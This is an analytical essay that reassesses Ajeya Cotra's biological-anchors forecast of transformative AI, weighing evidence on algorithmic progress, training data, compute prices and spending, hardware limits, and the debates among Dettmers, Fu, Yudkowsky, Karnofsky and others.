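| Language models, 2024 paper | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Many benchmarks on one scale | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Catch-up progress, MIRI's overall guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of these estimates, shows how a small sample can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and also worked on the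 2024 paper, gives a best guess, counting all training, of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He says his guess could easily change.

Cotra's forecast needs the rate of progress toward a capability that no model has reached yet, not the rate of catch-up progress. A company can train a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability for 3% of the compute, but somebody had to train the teacher first. The first developer of a transformative model has no teacher to copy, so catch-up measurements can overstate the rate that Cotra needs. They can also understate it, because they can't include the first-time gains that Hernandez and Brown described. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

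### Whether algorithms and compute are separate factors

Cotra's formula divides the compute requirement by an algorithmic gain that grows over time, regardless of training spending. Like most published estimates, it assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

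Researchers tried to account for the 2024 paper's total, a 22,000-fold saving in computing power between 2012 and 2023, by training small language models with and without the main innovations of those years. Most of the innovations saved less than a factor of two each. Together, including the change from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, they saved a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. Even with published estimates added for innovations the researchers hadn't tested, the total stayed under 100.

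Much of the rest seems to come from scale. The transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and by 29 at a higher one that took more compute. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the two curves to 2023 training budgets, the transformer's advantage grew to a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla, contributed another factor of 3.7, and all other changes contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of that in orders of magnitude.

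On this account, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing after 2017 because companies trained ever larger transformers, without any further invention. The measured rate of progress then depends on which older method a researcher uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers built as mixtures of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each input. The series improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but it does not improve compared with ordinary transformers because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

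If that is right, a halt in compute growth would hold back AI more than Cotra's formula implies, because most of the measured gain from better algorithms would stop too. In her formula, algorithms would keep improving every year.

The evidence has weak points. The LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures depend on extrapolating a curve by about five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation Ho calls heroic in his review for Epoch AI. Researchers spent years learning to tune transformers and gave large LSTMs much less attention, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments also leave out post-training. Ho points out that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale alone can't explain.

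In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tested this on a much smaller scale by rebuilding a 1989 network by Yann LeCun and colleagues that reads handwritten digits. The original took three days to train on a workstation, and the copy took about 90 seconds on his laptop. He then cut the errors by about 60% using training methods developed since 1989, without enlarging the network or the dataset. He concluded that cutting them much further would require more data and a larger network, and so more compute.

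Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. Developers therefore need compute both to identify better algorithms and to benefit from them.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

Part of the measured gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, objected that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for whatever remains after they account for compute. He argued that much of that remainder is better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the text heavily and add material written by other models or paid experts. Millidge saw signs that real algorithmic gains had begun to count for more, including new designs from DeepSeek and Google and the success of reinforcement learning.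 He attributed part of reinforcement learning's success to data too.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the gains from better data and better training recipes. They chose one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of these, using up to 1e19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy question-answering tests. Six years of better text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Using both cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give.

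That is half the yearly rate in the 2024 paper. Patel and Han thought their figure might be low partly because many of the recipe improvements are meant to stop very large runs from breaking down, so an experiment with small runs can't detect their value. On the other hand, better text might save less computing power in large models than it did in theirs, because large models have enough capacity to learn from poor text along with good, while small models need careful filtering. Their main worry about the future was that most of the text collections they tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can only refine a fixed stock so far.

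Steven Byrnes came to a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guessed that improvements to the core learning method, after the transformer itself, had saved less than tenfold since 2018. As a check he used nanochat, a program of Karpathy's that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing. GPT-2 had cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes divided the 600-fold fall roughly like this:

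| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software that fits the hardware better | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

He didn't check the split in detail, but the total illustrates that the cost of achieving a fixed result can fall quickly with only a modest contribution from new algorithms.

For predicting a date, the cause of the saving matters less than its size, as long as the saving continues. But different causes have different limits. The supply of text limits gains from filtering it, and the supply of compute limits gains that depend on scale. Cotra represented all these limits with a single cap on algorithmic progress, for which she had almost no evidence.

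### Practitioners and the rate

The paper Cotra relied on included the translation figure, so she already had evidence that language might improve faster than vision. Her mistake was to adjust for the reasons progress on a transformative task might be slower while giving less weight to the reasons Hernandez and Brown had offered for expecting it to be faster. Asking more practitioners in 2020 might not have helped, since most researchers who saw the 44-fold result found it surprisingly high. Even Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, assumed a rate equivalent to a 1.5- to 1.7-fold improvement a year, about half the later estimate of 3-fold.

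In 2020 it was harder to object that algorithms and compute can't be separated. Showing this for language models required training networks that most researchers had abandoned, at a range of scales.

Practitioners now broadly agree that the measured rate is high. Dario Amodei, a technical advisor on Cotra's draft, guessed in 2025 that it was about a factor of 4 a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the benchmark paper with Ho, wrote in a discussion of the MIRI estimate that he considered a factor of 3 a year too low for catch-up progress.

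Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of algorithmic progress counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. Its engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60%. Byrnes argues that Amodei might record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though the company's growth in compute already includes it. Byrnes admits that he has no experience training language models. But Amodei's figure is a guess about work that companies mostly keep secret, so outsiders can't check which of them is right.

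## Whether computing power can keep growing

If better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, progress in AI depends even more on whether developers can keep buying compute. Cotra assumed they could for decades, with the price of compute halving every two and a half years and spending on the largest run rising from $1 billion in 2025 to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's yearly output. She chose a share of one country's output over a share of world output because she thought global coordination would be weaker and found more precedents for national projects.

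### Price and spending by 2026

On Cotra's trend, a dollar buys 4e17 FLOP in 2025, so her $1 billion training run would use 4e26 FLOP. The largest actual run at that time was about the same size. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* describes a possible run of 2e29 FLOP as around 500 times larger than the most compute-intensive model to date, which implies that model used about 4e26 FLOP.

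Errors in price and spending could have cancelled out, so the price needs a separate check. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many large developers used in 2024 and 2025, does about 1e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If it rents for $2.50 an hour, a dollar buys 1.4e18 FLOP at full speed. But chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 20% to 40% of full speed, a dollar buys 3e17 to 6e17 FLOP, and the 4e26 FLOP run costs between $0.7 billion and $1.4 billion. Cotra's figures are within both ranges.

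Forecasters with strong records in other fields did worse on spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's numbers with those from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster, someone who had done unusually well in earlier contests, expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, would have cost more than $100 million on Cotra's price trend.

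Total investment has grown much faster than the cost of any single run. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasters expect roughly double that in 2026. US output is about $30 trillion a year, so this investment passed 1% of output in 2025 and would reach about 2.5% in 2026. Cotra's spending trend, which doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025, doesn't reach 1% until the early 2040s. However, her ceiling applies to one run, and a $1 billion run is about 0.003% of US output. The firms' investment also buys warehouses, data centres for other companies, and chips that will answer users' questions for years. The Wachters warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match.

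Epoch AI estimates that the United States could carry out a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, even allowing for limits on electricity, if it spent the same share of its economic output as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. That is twenty times the compute available in 2030 under Cotra's assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that the government would pool private companies' chips and have ample money and political support.

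Developers may not want the largest training run they can afford. OpenAI released a very large model in February 2025, announced its retirement two months later, and shut it down in July. Lockwood (2026) uses this history in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* to question the need for giant training clusters. The episode shows that a company may find a smaller model more useful to sell, but it doesn't show that larger runs had stopped improving models.

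### The dependence on Moore's law

Nostalgebraist thought Cotra's forecast depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper, every anchor eventually becomes affordable, including a rerun of evolution. As evidence, he noted that with Cotra's other inputs unchanged, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 34% if hardware prices stopped falling, 52% if they fell by about three orders of magnitude, and 78% if they fell by about four more.

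A reader replied that this pattern was unsurprising. Cotra had spread her probability over about 20 orders of magnitude of compute, so each additional order of magnitude should add about the same amount. Here it adds roughly six percentage points. The model also doesn't depend entirely on Moore's law, since more than a third of the probability remains without it.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replied in 2026 that continued hardware progress was only one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. He added that AI seems on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the law ended up mattering little. The meteor comparison understates the risk, because many specialists expect chip progress to slow and almost nobody expects a meteor. His claim about when AI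 will arrive is also a forecast.

His conclusion holds up better when tested with Cotra's formula. The table uses the central requirement of 3e34 FLOP and compares a price that keeps halving with one that stays at its 2025 level.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Date if prices keep falling | Date if prices stop falling in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra) | mid-2040s | about 2060 |
| 3 times (Epoch AI) | 2032 | 2034 |

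Nostalgebraist was right about the model with Cotra's inputs, where the date moves back by about fifteen years if prices stop falling. With the faster rate of algorithmic progress, the delay is only about two years, because algorithms and spending account for most of the progress before hardware has had time to improve much. The second row, which uses this faster rate, exceeds Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress. It also assumes that algorithmic progress wouldn't slow if hardware stalled, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

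The rising cost of chip factories is one reason to expect price declines to slow eventually. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, this cost doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, opened a factory in 2020 that cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, one factory would cost 1% of world output in the late 2040s, shortly after the date in Cotra's central case, and all of it by about 2080. The trend would have to hold for decades, but it suggests that past price declines came partly from growth in investment that can't continue forever.

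### A forecast that the money would run out

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, calculated when training would become unaffordable. They examined the trend from OpenAI's 2018 analysis of the same name, in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months.

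Lohn and Musser priced compute on Google's own AI chips at the advertised rental rate, assuming the chips ran constantly at full speed. A petaFLOPS-day, which is 8.6e19 FLOP, cost about $450, so GPT-3's 3,640 petaFLOPS-days came to about $1.65 million. By the end of 2021, a training run that kept up with the trend would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. They also extended the trend and compared its cost with the cost of large scientific projects.

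| Cost comparison | Amount | Date when the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Finding the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's output | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US annual output | more than $20 trillion | June 2026 |

Cheaper chips would extend the trend only slightly. The last date would move to November 2026 if FLOP per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Chip supply set a similar limit. On an estimate of 35 million new chips a year, by the end of 2025 one model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and might already have broken.

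Growth in training compute slowed rather than stopping abruptly, as Lohn and Musser had said it probably would. The old trend implied a run of more than 4e29 FLOP by mid-2025, a thousand times the size of the largest actual run. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and that actual run, compute grew about fourfold a year, compared with nearly twelvefold on the old trend.

Their predictions about what would follow have been less accurate. They thought progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms, better hardware and methods suited to particular problems than on massive increases in compute. Algorithms did improve quickly, but companies also kept increasing compute severalfold a year and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The exercise showed that one growth rate could not be sustained, but a wide range of slower rates, including the one Cotra's forecast used, remained possible.

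### Dettmers on the physics of computation

Tim Dettmers, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, has made the most direct charge that forecasters don't understand the technology. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes his earlier work on quantization, which reduces the number of bits used to store each number in a network. In December 2025 he published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He later said that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the essay's text from his dictation.

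Dettmers's essay attributes the views it criticizes to sloppy thinking that spreads in an echo chamber in the San Francisco Bay Area. He writes that "a lot of the thinking about superintelligence and AGI comes from Oxford-style philosophy." He says that this mixed with the Bay Area's rationalist culture, and that people there discuss hardware and scaling as if they were thought experiments. This amounts to accusing them of making claims outside their expertise, though the accusation fits theorists of superintelligence better than Cotra, whose forecast is largely about the cost of computation.

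Dettmers's technical argument begins with the two jobs a chip must do, which are transforming numbers and moving them from memory to the circuits that transform them. Smaller transistors keep making arithmetic more efficient, but the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. A processor's small, nearby memory is faster than its larger, more distant memory even though both use the same technology. Memory now takes up most of a chip's area. Dettmers says engineers could easily build a chip with enormous arithmetic speed, but its memory couldn't supply numbers fast enough to use it.

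A forecast based on FLOP per dollar can miss this problem because it measures the cost of arithmetic, not whether memory can supply data fast enough. Cotra gave several reasons why hardware progress might slow, but memory was not among them. The omission matters less if her calculations use the speeds chips achieve in practice, as the H100 example does.

Dettmers also says that the performance per dollar of graphics processors (GPUs) peaked around 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have added features that can each be added only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. Figures from Lohn and Musser support the early part of this account. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 offered only 5% more 32-bit FLOP per dollar than its V100 of 2017, and the larger gains came from using fewer bits.

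The H100 doesn't fit a peak in 2018. It does about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, and the A100 does 19.5 trillion. At $2.50 an hour, the H100 delivers about four times as many operations per dollar as the A100 did at Google's rental price when Lohn and Musser wrote. Some of that gain came from a fall in rental prices that also made older chips cheaper to rent. The forecast needs only the price of useful compute, so a series of one-time improvements counts as a trend for as long as engineers keep finding them.

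Dettmers thinks hardware improvements have nearly run out, and that improvements in how chips are connected within a rack will end in 2026 or 2027. He accepts that scaling laws hold, but worries that steady gains in performance require exponentially growing resources. Cheaper chips used to provide that growth. Without them, developers must increase their spending exponentially, and he expects one or perhaps two more years of scaling.

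The investment figures partly support this worry. If capital spending reaches $760 billion in 2026 and chips stop getting cheaper, each further doubling of compute purchases will double the bill. Two more doublings would take it to about $3 trillion a year, or a tenth of US output. But this limit comes from budgets, and knowledge of chip design isn't enough to predict when it will be reached, because that depends on how much investors will pay and how far prices fall.

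The claim in his title also depends on a demanding definition of AGI, which includes physical work. Dettmers argues that data from the physical world is too expensive to train robots for most of that work. Cotra's test is economic growth, which AI might affect enough without doing every physical job. Dettmers also compares computers with human brains, whose size he thinks is limited by the energy a pregnant woman can supply. Data centres don't share that limit, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, so the comparison is weak evidence of how capable AI can become.

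### Fu on unused capacity

Dan Fu answered Dettmers within days. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, at the company Together AI. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity, and answering users often uses a single-digit percentage. Better software and 4-bit training could make use of some of the idle capacity. Fu also argues that existing models reflected old hardware, because developers had not yet trained models on the largest clusters of new chips.

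Other evidence supports his description of waste. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports that Elon Musk's xAI was using about 11% of the capacity of roughly 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival told the outlet that most competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

That 40% figure also limits Fu's argument. Going from 20% to 40% doubles useful compute, which matches two and a half years of Cotra's price trend but only about half a year of recent growth in physical compute. Even perfect use would give a one-time fivefold gain over 20%. Better use of chips would delay the slowdown Dettmers expects but couldn't sustain growth for decades.

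Arithmetic with fewer bits has the same limit. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting a finished model from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers changed its scores by only about one or two points on several tests. NVIDIA sells the chips, though, and the result concerns running a model, which tolerates imprecision better than training does. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 16T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* describes a model released with a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so companies have already begun to use these gains. Lohn and Musser concluded too early, in 2022, that reductions in precision were quickly reaching practical limits.

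Dettmers and Fu later debated on The MAD Podcast. According to the episode, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they moved closer to agreeing that it is important to make AI useful and get people to adopt it. Fu said that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, which he considers among the hardest programming jobs, and Dettmers urged people to use agents or be left behind.

### What hardware expertise could settle

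Dettmers's account of memory and number formats rests on specialist knowledge, and Cotra's draft missed the part about memory. But generalists could learn this by asking specialists. Lohn and Musser, writing for policymakers with comments from specialists including Jared Kaplan, whose scaling law Cotra used, had already called the traffic between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Dettmers's prediction that AGI will never happen also depends on assumptions about robots, investment and future inventions, where expertise in quantization gives him less of an advantage.

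Practitioners don't agree on the prediction either. Fu has similar expertise and accepts that the constraints are real, but he reaches the opposite conclusion.

As of October 2026, the one or two years in Dettmers's prediction have not yet passed. He also suggested in late 2025 that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and September 2026 rules out a general plateau, although benchmark scores don't measure how much of the gain came from hardware. Cotra's price and spending figures for 2025 were close to the actual ones. She considered her hardware forecasts for after 2040 fairly unreliable, and they can't be tested yet.

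## How the choice of weights and framing drives the date

Dettmers and Fu drew opposite conclusions from similar knowledge of chips. People who use Cotra's formulas also get dates decades apart. Cotra expected readers to change her inputs. She included the model as code when she posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, and Ought, a research organisation, helped her connect it to a forecasting tool that shows what others have entered for each input. She put the plausible range for the median at 2040 to 2080.

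### One model, five dates

| Person | Occupation or background | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Philosophy | about 2030 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Doctoral student in machine learning | 2036 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at a foundation | 2050 |
| Rohin Shah | Machine learning researcher | about 2055 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Head of the foundation | 2060 |

Kokotajlo gave his figure from memory years later. Karnofsky's figure is a judgement based largely on the model, while the others come more or less directly from it.

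Hobbhahn and Shah both have experience of machine learning, but their dates are 19 years apart, with Cotra's between them. The dates from Kokotajlo and Karnofsky, who don't have that experience, are 30 years apart. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but nothing here suggests that a career in the field leads to a particular date. Some of Cotra's technical advisors, though, thought her probabilities were too low, partly because they gave more weight to the anchors with small compute requirements.

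The weights matter because each anchor becomes affordable at a different time. Cotra assumed a separate rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor, with a limit on the total reduction in compute. The last column below applies those assumptions to each anchor's median requirement, using her central-case prices and budgets.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Requirement halves every | Limit on the saving | Affordable by about |
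|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2028 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold | 2036 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2043 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2045 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2060 |
| Evolution | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold | after 2100 |

Someone certain of the short horizon would expect transformative AI around 2036, and someone certain of the long one would expect it around 2060. Most people are certain of neither, so their median estimate falls near the medium anchor.

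Shah put 30% on the short horizon, 40% on the medium and 10% on the long, and gave the genome anchor nothing. His weights alone would make his date only a few years earlier than Cotra's, though the two allocations look quite different. Suppose that by 2045 a developer can afford all of the lifetime anchor's range of requirements, nine tenths of the short-horizon range, and half of the genome and medium-horizon ranges. Cotra's weights then give a 43% chance by 2045, and Shah's give 47% plus whatever he allowed for the lifetime anchor.

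Shah got a later date than Cotra, partly because he assumed lower spending. If budgets were a tenth of Cotra's in every year, the medium anchor would become affordable around 2050 instead of 2045. So the difference between their dates depends heavily on how much companies and governments will pay, which isn't a question about machine learning.

Cotra's correspondence with Kokotajlo shows how a forecaster can turn a belief about AI into a weight. He thought a larger successor to GPT-3 might be enough for transformative AI. She told him to express this by putting most of his weight on the short-horizon anchor and narrowing its range, perhaps to between 0.1 and 30 seconds. He also suggested that a model with 1e15 parameters might become transformative after 30 years of simulated experience. She thought this unlikely but "not crazy," and suggested putting more weight on the lifetime anchor. He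 later stopped using the anchors and entered his own probabilities for each order of magnitude of compute.

Cotra's model spreads the 2020 compute requirement over 22 orders of magnitude but uses a single rate for the price of compute and a single rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor. In a 2022 passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Hobbhahn said this made the model overconfident. Moving from the medium anchor to the short one brings the date forward nine years. Keeping the medium anchor and using Epoch AI's rate of algorithmic progress, without Cotra's limits, brings it forward thirteen. Scott Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast, and he thinks a formal test of how the result responds to each input would have identified the rate of algorithmic progress as crucial.

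### Inputs that experience can inform

People who train models have evidence about some of these inputs. They know roughly what share of a chip's advertised speed a training run achieves, how many trial runs come before the final one, and how much text a model of a given size can use. They may also have a sense of how well skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, but in 2020 that sense came from models that could do very little, and even Shah had to borrow a formula about computer code.

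Experience helps much less in estimating what share of its output a rich country would spend on one training run, or how likely it is that rerunning evolution would be enough. It also doesn't directly show how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain. Cotra estimated that gap by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, which works only if there is some reason to expect a similar gap in AI.

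A defender of the method said in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a LessWrong discussion started by Yudkowsky, that this step worried him most. It was supported by an eight-page document. He wanted someone to state exactly which measurements count, add more examples, and repeat the comparison for the technology of 1950 or 2000 to see whether the gap stays about the same across fields. He also suggested a theory that might justify the step. If evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible design, then how well each performs may depend mainly on how much searching it has done, whatever it is designing. Nobody has tested this theory, and experience of training networks wouldn't be much help in testing it.

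The same writer called the method the worst way of predicting timelines except for all the others people have tried. He thought it should still change people's minds more than intuitions about how close AI feels. Another participant disagreed, reasoning that if an argument is weak, people could have produced a similar one for almost any date, so it should barely change anyone's estimate, even when nobody has a better argument. This disagreement is about how to reason from poor evidence, and people who train models have no special authority on that. Lin and Kokotajlo had similarly agreed that their remaining dispute over architecture came from different priors.

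### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2021 essay written as a dialogue between himself and a character who represents Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky describes somebody in 2006 who estimates how much computation AI would need from the amount that evolution performed. That estimate might have seemed the best available, because few people then expected gradient descent to train large networks well, but it would have been far too high. Yudkowsky thinks Cotra made the same kind of mistake with newer technology, because she calculated how much computation AI would need with methods researchers already knew, while the first people to build it would probably use a method with entirely different requirements.

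On this view, knowing how much computation a brain performs doesn't help, because brains and machines use computation differently, and nobody can convert the brain's figure into one for a machine without already knowing how to build the machine. Yudkowsky makes the same criticism of Moravec, who could have been right about the biology without knowing what a given amount of computing power would achieve.

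He also suspected that a GPT model enlarged to the size Cotra calls human, and trained by the methods of 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at around the level he expected of GPT-4. Nobody has trained a network that large, and developers have since added reasoning and heavy post-training, so the prediction remains untested in its original form. But the progress of the past five years makes it look less likely.

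He also cited Platt's Law, the half-joking rule that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years away, as Cotra's median did. He thought a model with so many adjustable inputs had produced the number forecasters find comfortable.

### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky replied that the draft never assumed developers would use the method whose cost it estimates. Cotra had argued that by the time one route to transformative AI becomes affordable, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. On that argument, a new paradigm would make transformative AI arrive earlier than her calculation suggests, and the calculation would still be a loose upper limit on the date. She treated 2050 as a central estimate only because other considerations, such as missing data, pushed the date later.

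In his essay on bounding timelines, Karnofsky says he doesn't expect a single enormous training run to produce transformative AI. He thinks narrow systems will become useful in more and more jobs, attracting money and generating data, until some combination of them can automate enough research. He contrasts Cotra's model, which leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. An enthusiastic reviewer commenting beneath *Draft report on AI timelines* instead likens the model's role in AI forecasting to that of climate models in climate forecasting, and argues that people should adapt it rather than average its answer with those of other methods.

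Karnofsky uses the model to decide which probabilities he finds defensible.

| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two thirds | one third to 90% |

He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060, since by then developers would be "swimming in compute" and would have had forty years to solve other problems. On most subjects, he would take mild surprise to mean a probability of 60% to 65%. Here he lowers it to 50% because he thinks a claim this large carries a burden of proof, a reason unrelated to machine learning.

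The ranges are wide, but they exclude some views. A median of 2030, like Kokotajlo's, implies more than a 50% chance by 2036, and Karnofsky said in 2021 that he had little sympathy for that. But he accepted that the model gave people who expected AI soon on other grounds no positive reason to lengthen their timelines. He meant the model for people who assumed transformative AI was nowhere near.

He was less impressed by Platt's Law. He thought a line fitted to past forecasts would have pointed to more than thirty years, and his own median was forty years away. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast, which he gives as 2010 to 2020, as impressively close for a prediction made decades ahead. That defence assumes his own expectation of about 2060 is correct, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that date.

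### What could prove either of them wrong

Karnofsky's argument puts an upper limit on the arrival date, so an early arrival can't refute it. If somebody builds transformative AI in 2032 by a method nobody has thought of yet, he can say that the known route would have become affordable later. It would count against him if compute became plentiful and decades of work on data and algorithms still failed, though he also gave a one in three chance that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century.

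Yudkowsky claimed that Cotra's estimate of 2050 was too late, which would be wrong if transformative AI arrived in 2050 or later. He also claimed that biological estimates have no connection with how much compute AI will need. That would look wrong if developers built transformative AI by scaling up roughly today's methods, using an amount of effective compute near one of the anchors. If this happened in the early 2030s, Yudkowsky would have been right that 2050 was too late but wrong about the reason for Cotra's error.

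Alexander judged the exchange similarly in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He thought Cotra's expectation of steady progress had mostly proved correct so far. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if current methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, people would probably discover better ones sooner, so AI would arrive before 2050 whether or not deep learning worked quickly. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right, though no new paradigm has been needed so far.

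Alexander also defended the spread of anchors, arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and that keeping only a human-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The dates calculated above are consistent with his argument, since the medium anchor alone gives 2045.

A reply on LessWrong later that month was much harsher. Its writer compared the draft with a Fermi estimate, a quick calculation that multiplies several rough guesses. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of about 4.6. When he estimated the number of car dealerships in the United States this way, he was off by a factor of ten. The method works because each guess is roughly right, so a single guess with no connection to reality makes the final answer meaningless.

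He also objected to averaging the anchors. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing and make independent errors, but he saw Cotra's anchors as rival hypotheses, so averaging them would help only if whoever chose them understood the problem. He took the evolution anchor, whose estimate comes mostly from the brains of microscopic worms, as a sign that she had not understood it. In an analogy he admitted was exaggerated, he said a government wouldn't trust an economist whose forecast balanced the Second Coming against the arrival of friendly aliens, even if the middle of the forecast looked sensible.

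He has a point, because the cancellation doesn't show that the middle anchor is correct. But Cotra included evolution as an extreme case with a weight of 10%, and we can't infer much from its oddness about the estimate for a brain-sized network, which depends on its own assumptions about synapses and training data.

The LessWrong writer also disputes Alexander's view that using more compute at answer time was a minor change. He thinks it explains much of the recent acceleration and is the kind of surprise Yudkowsky predicted. A commenter replied that it gave developers perhaps two years of progress cheaply but soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't keep replacing larger training runs. How much credit Yudkowsky deserves for his mechanism depends on what counts as a paradigm, which he hadn't defined precisely.

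### Scoring forecasts before the event

Yudkowsky rarely gives dates, so his forecasts are hard to score. Astral Codex Ten mentions that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on AI by 2030, though not entirely seriously. The bet was about AI killing everyone. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* combined it with a 2022 remark about whether newborn children would live to see kindergarten, and inferred a median of 2028 to 2030. The same participant guessed that Cotra's equivalent date, for AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself, would have been about 2056.

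He judged that Yudkowsky would have done better if such AI arrived before 2037, and Cotra if it came later. He put the chance that it would arrive by then at 55%, so he considered Yudkowsky very slightly ahead.

Yudkowsky's forecast proves more accurate than Cotra's if AI arrives before a dividing line. Whether that line falls at 2037 depends on how one measures error. Counting from 2020, Yudkowsky's implied wait is eight to ten years and Cotra's is 36, so an arrival around 2037 or 2038 would make both wrong by about the same factor. If error is measured in years instead, the line moves to about 2042, which favours Yudkowsky.

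Yudkowsky objected that he had never offered a date to compete with Cotra's. He had told her that nobody knew, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her date was too late. The other participant answered that calling people fools for believing in 2050 implies confidence in a date well before it. He also thought Cotra would deserve credit for resisting forecasts of AI by 2027 if those turn out to be too early.

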